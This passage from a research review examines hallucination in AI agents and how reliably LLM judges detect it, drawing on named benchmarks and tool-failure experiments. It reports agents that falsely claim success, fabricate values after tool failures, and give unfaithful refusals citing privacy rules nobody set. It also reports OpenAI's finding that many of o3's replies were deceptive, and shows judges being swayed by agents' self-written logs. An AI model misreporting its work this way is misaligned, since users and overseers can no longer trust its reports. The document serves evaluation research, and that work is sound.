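Agents that answer questions about public software show how much a judge can tell from its own knowledge. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), three models looked for where functions and classes are defined in 16 code repositories. The agents could list directories and read files, and they produced 1,917 usable traces. A fixed rule counted an answer as grounded only if every file path, function and other identifier in it matched something in a file the agent had opened.

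DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged each answer in two ways. As a trace-aware judge, it had the tool results and assessed whether they supported every claim. As a trace-blind judge, it had only the question and the answer and assessed whether the answer was correct. Because the two judges assessed different things, the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the trace. It does show how well a verdict on correctness indicates whether an answer is grounded.

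| Agent, default prompt | Correct answers | Correct and grounded by the rule | Correct among those the trace-blind judge approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49.7% | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.8% | 0.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 3.4% | 11.5% |

For the two larger agents, the trace-blind judge's approval was a fairly good sign that an answer was correct, presumably because the judge knew some of the code. But none of the correct answers counted as grounded under the rule. For the smallest agent, approved answers were correct about as often as its answers overall (11.5% versus 10.9%). Similarly, a flag on one of the 100 claims was no more informative than a random pick.

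Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the larger agents answered from memory instead of reading the files. Their own figures make this doubtful as a full explanation. Memory should work best for famous code, but under the default prompt the agents answered correctly about 52% of the time on little-known repositories and only 24% on famous ones. The rule is also strict enough to reject a path that the agent saw only in a directory listing, or a long answer that contains a single identifier from an unopened file, so some of the "ungrounded" answers had partial support in the trace.

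The trace-aware judge was stricter still, accepting 6.4% of answers as supported, while the rule accepted 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but mainly because both rejected most answers. They agreed little more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Refusals explain part of the gap, since the rule passes an answer that contains nothing to check. Without human labels for grounding, it is unclear which verdicts were right.

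More evidence doesn't necessarily improve a judge's verdict. In *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out office tasks, and a grading program checks their tool calls and the servers' records against fixed rules, such as one that forbids emailing anyone the task has not authorised. Ye and colleagues gave a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the complete transcript with every tool call, along with the grading program's source code. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found in more than 2,000 traces from five models.

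Ye and colleagues then added the servers' full logs to the judge's input. The judge missed the same 12 violations and raised 2 false alarms on 50 clean traces, where it had raised none without the logs. Two human reviewers, who did not know which system had flagged what, agreed with the program on all 12. When the team extended the transcript-only test to 14 models, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations.

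The judge had both the rule and the records but did not reliably apply the rule to the records. Those cases involved forbidden actions rather than invented claims, but checking exact values in a reply raises a similar problem. A program can search the tool results for a value like "B7" without overlooking anything, which leaves the judge to check paraphrases and inferences.

False reports of success are closer to hallucination. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined agents that said they had completed a task when the environment's state showed otherwise. It used 9,876 traces from *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*, and 1,879 from AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that work through API calls. In *τ²-bench* domains where only the agent can act on the system, 45% to 48% of failures included a false report of success. In the *τ²-bench* telecom domain, where the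 user can also act, the share was 3%.

Advani tested five judges with five kinds of prompt and gave them the full task specifications. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen trace without one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on *τ²-bench*, and the same judges reached only 0.54 on AppWorld. The judges relied on confident closing language in *τ²-bench* and on the amount of activity in AppWorld, rather than on whether the agent had changed anything.

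Simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored 0.83 and 0.95 on tasks they had not seen in training. At the same flag rate, they found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. They do this by learning which patterns tend to accompany false success across many traces. The identical-view argument still holds, because they would give two identical inputs the same score. They also need labelled examples from the domain where they will be used, and Advani recommends them for choosing which traces to examine first, not for final verdicts.

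### Incomplete traces and self-reports

If the log keeps only the start of each tool result and the gate comes after the cut, the judge again cannot tell a retrieved gate from an invented one. A judge that treats missing support as proof of invention will flag both. A missing tool description can cause similar errors, because the judge may not know what a bare field in the result means.

*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests what web agents do when the page a user asked for is behind a paywall, deleted or otherwise blocked. The judge receives a heavily shortened trace that usually leaves out tables, file contents and intermediate numbers. Its prompt therefore forbids it to call an answer unsupported or fabricated just because the trace does not show the value or the calculation.

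A program checks where an answer came from by comparing it with the values in all the task's pages and using the log of web requests to identify which pages the agent opened. An answer counts as a fabrication only if its value matches no page, or matches only pages the agent never opened. A report that only explains why no value could be found counts as an abstention. Combined with these checks, the judge agreed with human experts on more than 95% of a sample of cases.

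The method works well in the simulated part of the benchmark because the requested version of a document has its own fictional value, and altered versions and lookalike pages have different ones. An agent could hardly guess such a value, and a match shows which version the value came from. Ordinary data are less distinctive. A baggage allowance of 23 kg would match the rules of many airlines, so the evaluator would also need to know which page the agent had open and which flight the allowance was for.

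The opposite danger is that the judge may believe the agent's own account of its work when the trace includes one. Xu (2026) tested this in *Don't Read the Log* with agents that generate video, using 109 short clips. Each clip was meant to show a particular event, such as a woman drinking from a mug, but the event was missing from 59 of them. Judges received still frames from each clip, with or without an execution log stating that the event had taken place.

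| Judge | Clips without the event accepted: no log | With a log that reports the event | With the log and an instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 12% |

Logs of a different event had the reverse effect. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 82% of the correct clips without a log and none with the contradictory log. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 were as steady as GPT-5.4-mini, although Xu tested them on only 67 and 26 clips, respectively. The weakness therefore depends on the model, and an evaluator should test a judge for it before giving that judge the whole trace.

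A log can mislead a judge even if it contains no explicit false statement. In a simulated workflow, the judge decided whether the agent had to generate a clip again. The log contained only the plan and a status line showing that the video tool had run successfully. As the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 72% of the failed clips at once, so the agent never repaired them. By the end, the judge had approved every clip, but only 28% showed the event. When Xu added the smaller model's verdicts to the log for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, the larger model's acceptance of failed clips rose from 25% to 69%.

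Xu proposes "least-privilege judging", in which the judge receives only the kind of evidence that can settle the question. The judge sees the frames when deciding what a clip shows, and the log when deciding whether the agent followed a procedure. In the same workflow, this method raised the share of clips that really showed the event to 86% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 92% with Qwen3-VL-32B. With the 8B model the cost tripled, because the agent had to regenerate the failed clips.

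The study concerns images, but its principle also applies to claims about retrieved data. To check "Your flight leaves from gate B7", a judge needs the flight number, the tool call and the tool result. The agent's private note that it has "confirmed the gate" adds no evidence and could sway the verdict. Withholding such notes would not remove misleading wording in the tool result.

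## Benchmarks of multi-turn conversations and agent records

Researchers build two kinds of benchmark for hallucination in conversations and agent records. Frequency benchmarks measure how often models hallucinate when they answer questions or carry out tasks. The result, such as a hallucination rate of 40%, is only as reliable as the judge that counted the hallucinations. Detection benchmarks measure how well a detector finds known errors in a set of records. A detection accuracy of 70% does not show how common hallucinations are, because the benchmark's builders chose how many faulty records to include.

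*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early dataset of conversations between two copies of ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The conversations cover general knowledge, everyday tasks such as bookings, personal chit-chat and school mathematics. Where one copy played a human user, the researchers rewrote lines that no person would say and had the models continue from there. Annotators found hallucinations in 43% of the 1,103 conversations, and in 36% of those about everyday tasks. As a detector of hallucinations, GPT-4 caught 38% of the conversations that contained them and ChatGPT-3.5 caught 3%. The definition of hallucination was broad and included off-topic remarks and arithmetic mistakes. The models had no tools, so annotators could not check claims against tool results.

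### Claims checked against a cited page

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models hallucinate over three turns. Its 950 opening questions include 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One asks whether a witness may testify about something a mechanic said the night before an alleged assault. After each of the first two replies, a language model playing the user reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

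Outside coding, the judge checks claims one at a time. An extractor picks out claims that cite a reference, and the evaluators sample up to five from each reply. A planning model then searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds and fetches whole pages and PDFs, because search snippets often leave out the relevant passage. Another step selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. The judge, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as hallucinated.

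The second test catches errors that a quick look at the reference would miss. In one case, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

For coding, the judge reads the whole reply and marks it as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

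| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These were the strongest models tested, and both date from late 2025. Among the 15 configurations without web search, average rates ran from 54% to 85%. Search helped most with research and medical questions. It did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus on coding, where the rates rose slightly. The average combines rates per claim in three domains with a rate per reply in coding, so it is not the chance that a given statement is wrong.

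Web search reduced bad references proportionally more than unsupported content. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28% to 6%, while the share not supported by their source fell from 74% to 52%. For Opus, bad references fell from 39% to 7% and unsupported content from 84% to 30%. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, so they often cited papers they could not read in full. Opus cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so some of the difference between them may come from Opus choosing easier sources.

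In the domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. The models see their own earlier replies, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. Follow-up questions may also be harder than opening ones, which would raise the rate even if no errors carried over. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation. Those conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gave the models less opportunity to make things up.

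More reasoning reduced hallucinations only up to a point. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46% of claims with reasoning switched off, 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. With more reasoning, both models cited more sources, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

The high rates partly reflect the choice of obscure subjects. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about little-known artworks and papers, and about invented ones. Models guessed more often about the real items and declined to answer more often about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess because they have usually picked up some trace of a real item, even an obscure one.

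To check the judge, two annotators labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97% of references and 88% of content verdicts. The annotators agreed with each other on 93% of content verdicts. The judge's error on content verdicts matters little for a rate of 80%, but it could hide a real difference between two models at 30% and 35%.

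This procedure checks a claim against the page it cites, which may differ from the tool result the model received. Suppose the airline assistant writes that the baggage allowance is 23 kg and cites the airline's baggage page. The claim passes if the page gives 23 kg, even if the assistant guessed the figure and never opened the page. If the assistant read 23 kg in the booking record but cited a page that doesn't mention it, the claim fails even though it is grounded and only the citation is wrong. The procedure also skips claims without a reference, such as those about a departure gate or an account balance, which may have no public page to cite. The rates therefore describe how well models support public facts with public sources, and are a poor estimate of how often an assistant misreports a private database.

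### Claims checked against what the agent saw

*EVIDENT* comes closer to testing grounding. Its judge works only from screenshots captured during the run. It has 220 tasks, 70 on English-language websites and 150 on Korean ones. For each task, annotators listed what an agent would have to see on the site to justify an answer. In a typical task, the user asks for compact furniture for occasional guests, and the list includes evidence that the item can serve as a bed and that its dimensions suit a small room. The agent can choose any item and take any route through the site, as long as it sees the listed evidence.

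The benchmark has three measures, each stricter than the one before:

- task success: the final answer appears to fulfil the request
- evidence success: the agent also saw all the required evidence
- grounded success: that evidence also supports the answer's main claims

| Agent | Language | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | English | 87% | 70% | 56% |
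| Claude | English | 80% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT | English | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| Gemini | Korean | 81% | 71% | 45% |
| Claude | Korean | 74% | 42% | 30% |
| GPT | Korean | 57% | 44% | 27% |

On the English tasks, Claude scored ten points higher than GPT on task success but about sixteen points lower on grounded success. An evaluator who measured only task success would rank Claude first, which is the wrong order for a user who needs to trust the details.

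Across both languages, the Gemini agent completed 183 tasks, but only 107 met all three conditions. In 48 others, it saw the required evidence but claimed more than the evidence showed. In the remaining 28, it had not seen everything it needed. In one completed but ungrounded task, a user asks what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent lands on a search page with loosely related results such as "Diabetes Burnout", then answers that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. In another, the agent never leaves Coursera's landing page but recommends a data analytics course and describes it as suitable for beginners.

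*EVIDENT* labels the 28 cases "hallucinated success", which is broader than hallucination as defined here. An agent that recommends a sofa bed and reports its price correctly, but never looks up its dimensions, would get this label without making an unsupported claim. The 48 cases in which the answer went beyond the evidence fit the definition better. The label seems reliable, since three reviewers unanimously found required evidence missing in 25 of the 27 Gemini runs they examined.

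Stopping early does not fully explain the poor grounding, since Gemini's grounded successes on Korean sites averaged 16 steps, fewer than the average of 19 for all its task successes. On a separate rubric, the three commercial agents passed 91% of English tasks for understanding the request but only 53% for grounding the answer in evidence.

The judge's agreement with human labels also depended on its input. The judge first extracts a list of visible evidence from the screenshots, matches it to the answer's claims and the required checks, and then gives a verdict. With this method, it agreed with human labels on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on their length, compared with 58% to 72% when it received the screenshots directly. Adding text read from earlier screenshots barely helped, which suggests that the benefit came from gathering the evidence before judging. However, anything missed during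 extraction is lost. In one run, a product photo supported the answer, but the extracted list left out the relevant details, so the judge could not verify the claims.

### Finding the first faulty step

When a detector flags a whole record, a developer learns that something went wrong, but not whether to fix the plan, the tool call or the reply. Two detection benchmarks therefore also score detectors on finding the step where an error began.

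*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 records, averaging 7.6 steps, from seven agent systems that answered questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge or carried out sequences of tool calls. A record counts as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the reference answer, which is a test of correctness rather than grounding. By this test, 443 of the records are hallucinated.

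The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. In one record, the agent's first step mixes up which regions the letters X, Y and Z stand for. The agent then passes the mistake to a Python tool and gets a wrong result. Comparing the answer only with the tool result would miss the error, as with the search for flights to Berlin. Human annotators chose the same step in 78% of cases before discussing their disagreements.

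Models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right step in 41% of the hallucinated records, the best result among 13 models with the standard prompt. GPT-5 found it in 33%, which rose to 43% when it read the record one step at a time and gave a verdict after each. That method used more than three times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). GPT-5 also did worse on longer records. With the standard prompt, it scored 40% on records of up to five steps and 24% on those with eleven or more.

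Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. These include leaving out a necessary call, filling in a wrong argument and calling an irrelevant tool. Five proprietary models averaged 12% on them, compared with 55% on reasoning errors, and choosing a step at random would have scored 7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 19%. A missing call leaves no faulty text, and a wrong argument can look normal unless the detector checks it against the user's earlier request.

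On the simpler question of whether a record contained any hallucination, GPT-5 was right 71% of the time, while a detector that flagged every record would have been right 64% of the time. Liu and colleagues chose unusually difficult records on purpose. They removed very short records and runs that ended without a proper answer, then kept only those on which four models disagreed about the verdict or the responsible step. All four were among the 13 models tested. The scores therefore understate how well these models would do on an ordinary mix of records.

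*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* inserts errors deliberately instead. Its benchmark, HaluCheck, has two parts, factual texts and agent records, both in English and Chinese. For the agent part, the researchers took real records from public datasets and had a language model alter a single turn, then adjust the later turns so that the conversation still made sense. Three models from different companies wrote the alterations, and the researchers kept a record only if all three rated its quality highly enough.

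| Planted error | Original record | Altered record | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent plans to search for an actor's films | It decides to try Australian productions first, because the actor is Australian | 73% |
| Tool use | The agent clicks "Next / Find Your Destination" | It claims to see a confirmation prompt and clicks "YES" | 82% |
| Perception | The tool returns author ID 5, and the agent reports 5 | The agent reports 8 | 84% |

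Perception errors are the closest to a hallucinated claim in a reply, because the agent misstates what a tool returned. Planning errors can be debatable. For example, starting with Australian films is a poor assumption, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a false statement.

The detector receives the full record with the tool definitions and answers that it contains a hallucination, that it doesn't, or that the detector is uncertain. An uncertain answer earns half a point:

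accuracy = (correct verdicts + 0.5 × uncertain verdicts) ÷ all records

The test set has equal numbers of clean and altered records, so a detector that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%, as would one that flagged everything. In practice, the half points for "uncertain" answers hardly mattered, because none of the 14 models gave that answer for more than 2.2% of agent records in either language. But on the text part, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of the English descriptions of invented people and things. Models seem better at detecting gaps in their knowledge than at detecting when they have lost track of a long record.

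GPT-5.4 had the best accuracy on English agent records, at 72.36%, and two Gemini models came within a quarter of a percentage point. Twelve of the 14 models scored between 66% and 72.3%, and only the small Llama 3.1 8B was near chance, at 53%. On Chinese records, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 64.55%, while the other 13 models scored between 46% and 55%. The models caught most planted errors, so accuracies this low mean they also flagged many clean records.

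The gap between languages is hard to interpret, partly because the Chinese set was built from different source records rather than translated from the English one. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of the English alterations to be valid, but only 84% of the Chinese ones. Only half the records are altered, so even if every invalid alteration led to a wrong label, that would account for only about eight points of accuracy in Chinese. Most of the shortfall must have another cause.

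The best HaluCheck scores for locating the first faulty turn were 76% in English, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 68% in Chinese, from Qwen3-30B-A3B. These scores are not directly comparable with the 41% in *AgentHallu*, because HaluCheck counts only the faulty records that the detector has already flagged, while *AgentHallu* counts all faulty records. A detector that flags 80 of 100 faulty records and finds the right turn in 60 would score 75% by HaluCheck's method and 60% by *AgentHallu*'s. HaluCheck's score can be misleading, since Qwen3-30B-A3B had the best result in Chinese but was only 46% accurate at telling faulty Chinese records from clean ones, which is below chance.

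Flags would also be less reliable in practice than in a balanced test set. A detector that flags 80% of faulty records and 36% of clean ones is 72% accurate when half the records are faulty, and 69% of its flags are correct. If only 5% of records were faulty, about 10% of its flags would be correct.

### Planted and natural errors

An evaluator who plants an error, for example by changing author ID 5 to 8, knows which turn is wrong, what it should say and which later statements depend on it. Annotators of natural records have to work this out, and in *AgentHallu* they initially disagreed about the responsible step in more than a fifth of cases. An evaluator can also plant as many rare errors as a test needs and vary how obvious they are. A detector that misses a reported 8 when the tool returned 5 has a weakness that its developer should fix, even if agents rarely make that exact mistake.

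Planted errors cannot be used to measure how often agents go wrong, and they may differ in kind from natural errors. To plant a perception error, the researchers distort a result that the tool returned, so the record contains a value that contradicts the claim. Natural hallucinations often supply information the tool never returned. If a flight tool returns no gate and the assistant writes "B7", nothing in the record contradicts the claim, and the detector has to recognize that support is missing. Unsupported claims far outnumbered contradicted ones in the human study behind *VISTA*, so a test made mostly of altered values could overstate how well a detector finds invented ones.

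Another risk is that a detector will learn to recognise the style of the altered passages instead of the errors in them. One model ran the original task, and another wrote the error and smoothed over the turns that followed, so the altered passages may differ in style from the rest. Two small Qwen3 models trained on HaluCheck's planted errors became better at finding planted errors in records they had not seen, but their performance dropped on the natural records from *AgentHallu*. The two datasets also differ in their tasks and in what they count as a hallucination, so style may not fully explain the result. Still, a developer who tested these models only on planted errors would have missed the drop.

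The researchers also tested whether models that are good at detecting planted errors are also good at detecting natural ones. For English texts, the 14 models' accuracies on the two had a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). For agent records, the correlation was 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. Two other measures on agent records correlated more strongly, at 0.87 for the share of faulty records each model caught and 0.72 for the share of its flags that were correct. The researchers conclude that the benchmark is a useful proxy for natural errors. That seems fair for texts but doubtful for agent records, at least for choosing a detector by its overall accuracy. However, most of the English accuracies are so close together that it would be hard to rank the models consistently even with a good benchmark.

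Natural records also have biases. The filter in *AgentHallu* favours cases on which current models disagree, and the agents behind its records ran mainly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The conversations in *DiaHalu* are even older. As models improve, the mistakes in such collections become less typical of the systems people use, and replacing the records means paying annotators again. Planting errors in records from newer agents is cheap, but the planted set alone cannot show whether those agents still make such errors.

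Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by keeping a correct answer unchanged and deleting the values that support it from the tool result, as Ivanov and colleagues do in *ToolHACE*. The wording of the answer stays natural, and the missing values resemble the gaps that real assistants fill. But the assistant had those values when it wrote the answer, so the test cannot show whether it would have made them up without them. Testing that requires breaking the tool before the assistant replies.

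## Experiments with failed tools and unexpected tool results

Researchers test whether an assistant makes up information that a tool failed to supply by making the tool fail on purpose. They get the assistant to call the tool, replace the result with one they wrote, and check whether the reply reports that result truthfully. Because they wrote the result, they know which values in the reply could have come from the tool.

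In 2025, OpenAI trained and tested GPT-5 with tools, such as the web browser, that were disabled or returned error codes. On browsing tasks with broken tools, OpenAI classified 61% of replies from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, compared with 11% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 during training for admitting that it could not complete such tasks. Error codes are an easy case, however, because the model can see that something went wrong.

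### Signalled and unsignalled failures

A failure is *signalled* if the tool result reports an error, such as a timeout or server error. It is *unsignalled* if the result has a success status but contains no usable value, as with the empty gate field in the airline example.

The software between the model and the tool also affects what reaches the model. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its documentation page *Errors* distinguishes tool errors, which reach the model as results with an error flag, from protocol errors, which never reach the model. An accepted proposal for the same standard, *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, reclassified invalid arguments as tool errors so that the model could read the message and correct the call. An error flag doesn't help if the tool returns null and reports success. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool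 Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool library called ToolUniverse, concludes that evaluators should test the whole chain from agent to tool, because the fault is not always in the tool alone.

### A benchmark of unusable results

For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional systems in areas such as banking, inventory, flights and medical results. Each question asks for an exact value, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. Since the accounts and patients do not exist, the model cannot know the answer from training. Every system has eight questions for each of eight failure types.

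The program forces the model to call the tool on its first turn, allows more calls on the next two turns, and then forbids them. Every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying never helps. Runs that end without a reply stay in the total, which can only lower the measured rates. The main model is Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the question, the tool result, the reply and a description of what the tool can do, and chooses one of four labels.

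| Label | Gives a value | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | No | Declines, and the tool result supports the stated reason | The service returned an unreadable value |
| Unfaithful refusal | No | Declines, but the tool result does not support the stated reason | The assistant is not able to access balances |
| Hedged | Yes | Warns that the value may be unreliable | The balance appears to be #Zx!!, which may be corrupted |
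| Fabrication | Yes | Gives no warning | The balance is $4,182.30 |

Fabrication has a broader meaning here than inventing a value that no source gave. It includes presenting "#Zx!!" as the balance, or reading missing data as zero. For N replies, of which F are fabrications and U are unfaithful refusals, the two main measures are:

- fabrication rate = F ÷ N
- dishonest rate = (F + U) ÷ N

The main analysis uses 688 questions and leaves out the 336 that ask for something the tool was never meant to provide. With a prompt like one an operator might write, which instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 97 replies (14.10%) were dishonest, and 96 of those were fabrications. Only one of the study's 5,111 replies was hedged, meaning that it passed on a doubtful value with a warning.

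The table gives the dishonest rate for each failure type under three prompts: one that only sets the task, the operator-style prompt, and the prompt that comes with smolagents, a framework for building agents. Each figure is based on 86 replies.

| Failure | What the tool returns | Task only | Operator-style | smolagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted | "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
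| Corrupted | Garbled text instead of the value | 16.3% | 23.3% | 24.4% |
| Stale | Outdated information or an unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| Wrong structure | No field for the value | 11.6% | 14.0% | 4.7% |
| Empty | No usable data, such as null | 5.8% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Truncated | A result that stops before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Server error | An error status | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
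| Timeout | An error status | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the operator-style prompt, none of the 172 replies to signalled failures was dishonest. The overall dishonesty rate of 14.10% therefore depends on how many failures are signalled, and six of the eight types are not. If half the failures were signalled, the same results would give an overall rate of about 9%.

In the two worst types, something else appears where the value should be. A reply that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, but the user would notice that something was wrong, unlike with an invented figure. For the airline's missing gate, the 8.1% for empty results is a better guide than the 45.3%.

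Many developers build agents with frameworks that supply ready-made instructions for the model. Sethi and colleagues read the instructions in nine frameworks and found that none included guidance on what to do when a tool fails. They tested three of the frameworks with their instructions unchanged. The dishonest rate was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI, whose instructions most firmly require a final answer. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a simpler procedure that replayed a single turn and included all the questions, so they are only roughly comparable with the smolagents figure.

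Telling the model to rely on the tool may itself increase dishonesty. The dishonest rate was 10.17% when the prompt only set the task, and 12.06% with a stricter version of the instruction, which was still lower than with the ordinary version. On three other models, adding the ordinary instruction raised the fabrication rate by 17 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), 15 points (gpt-oss-20b) and 6 points (gpt-oss-120b). The smaller models also had higher rates overall. These models all date from 2025 and were tested under only three prompts, so the percentages may not hold for newer models.

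### The status line

Sethi and colleagues tried five additions to the operator-style prompt on half of the systems, then tested the best one on the other half. This addition requires the model to begin its answer with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The model must choose FAILED whenever the tool has not returned a usable value, and the instruction lists examples of unusable results, such as a null, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text.

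| Prompt | Dishonest rate | Replies that became honest | Replies that became dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-style | 14.10% | – | – |
| With the status line added | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |
| With an instruction to verify added | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |
| With "rely on the tool" replaced by "verify" | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |

All three changes prompt the model to check the tool result. Sethi and colleagues attribute the status line's advantage to its naming a failure state, which gives the model something acceptable to write instead of an answer when the check fails. A model told only to verify still has an instruction to answer and no stated alternative.

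This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it. The status-line instruction also lists kinds of unusable results, and the list matches most of the failure types in the benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from the list. Testing a version that named the failure state without giving examples would help separate the two effects.

A bigger gap is that every tool result in the benchmark is unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score, so the experiment cannot measure how often the status line makes a model withhold a value that the tool returned. An operator would need to test the status line on working lookups before adopting it.

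The line also helped less in the frameworks. It cut the dishonest rate from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents. With CrewAI, it cut the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on the systems held back for testing.

A program can find the status line with a simple text search. More than 99.6% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports, while 46% to 49% of those without the line were fabrications, so a missing line is a good reason to inspect a reply. However, the line covers only the lookup, and some replies correctly marked it FAILED but then gave a false explanation.

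Agents' statements about their own work are not always this reliable. Advani found a false-success rate of 75.8% among coding agents in AppWorld that assessed their own work and stated whether they had succeeded. The status line is easier to get right because the model can fill it in by looking at the tool result. To know whether a whole task succeeded, an agent may need to check the state of another system.

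### True and false reasons for refusing

A judge that doesn't know what a tool provides can mistake an honest refusal for a dishonest one. For example, if the airline's tool provides departure times but not gates, the judge may think the assistant is making an excuse when it truthfully tells the traveller that it can't look up gates.

The 336 questions that Sethi and colleagues left out have this problem. A human annotator checked ten replies to such questions that the judge had labelled as unfaithful refusals and found none of the labels correct. On the remaining 688 questions, 0% to 1.74% of replies were unfaithful refusals, depending on the prompt. An evaluator who scored all the questions without the tool descriptions could have concluded that unfaithful refusals were much more common.

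One human annotator labelled only 30 replies and agreed with the judge on 94.4% of those within the tool's scope, which corresponds to 17 of 18. The judge found all ten fabrications in the sample, but a judge that misses one fabrication in four would still find all ten about 6% of the time. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the main model. Sethi and colleagues tried a second judge but dropped the comparison because the second judge never used the label for unfaithful refusals.

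In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) looked for cases where a model blamed its refusal on a safety or privacy rule that nobody had set. The experiment used 12 stubs, simple functions that stand in for business tools such as HR records, account balances and medical records. Each returned one of four unsignalled failures: an empty list, a null, an unfamiliar error code with a success status, or a record containing only an identifier. Four models answered 30 routine requests under each condition. The study excluded runs that ended in errors, which left 396 replies.

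A judge sorted the responses into honest reports of a technical failure, fabrications and unfaithful refusals. Singh then repeated the experiment with added instructions to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information.

| Model | Fabrication, neutral prompt | Unfaithful refusal, neutral prompt | Unfaithful refusal, privacy wording |
|---|---|---|---|
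| GPT-4o | 55.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.8% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| All | 56.6% | 0.25% | 3.95% |

The overall fabrication rate of 56.6% is far above the rates that Sethi and colleagues measured, largely because Singh's definition is much broader and includes any reply that treats an empty result as a finding. One example of a fabrication is the reply that "there is no profile data available" for a user. An example of an honest report is the reply that the model was unable to retrieve the profile and that the data may not be available. These replies tell the user nearly the same thing, and the first may even be grounded if the tool searched the right records and found none. The 56.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models invent values.

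The unfaithful refusals are easier to recognise. When asked for a patient's allergy history, a model replied that it could not access medical records because of "privacy and security protocols", but the tool had actually failed to return usable data. An operator reading this might think the assistant was following a rule and never learn that the lookup was broken. Nine of the 15 unfaithful refusals under the privacy wording were about medical records, and none were about financial or stock data.

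The increase from one refusal in 396 to 15 in 380 is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear. Given the added instruction not to share confidential information, a cautious model might have withheld a medical record even if the tool had returned one. Singh did not run the same requests with working tools, so the experiment cannot distinguish refusals caused by the failed lookup from those caused by ordinary overcaution. Whatever the cause, the stated reason is misleading if the user takes it to mean that a record exists.

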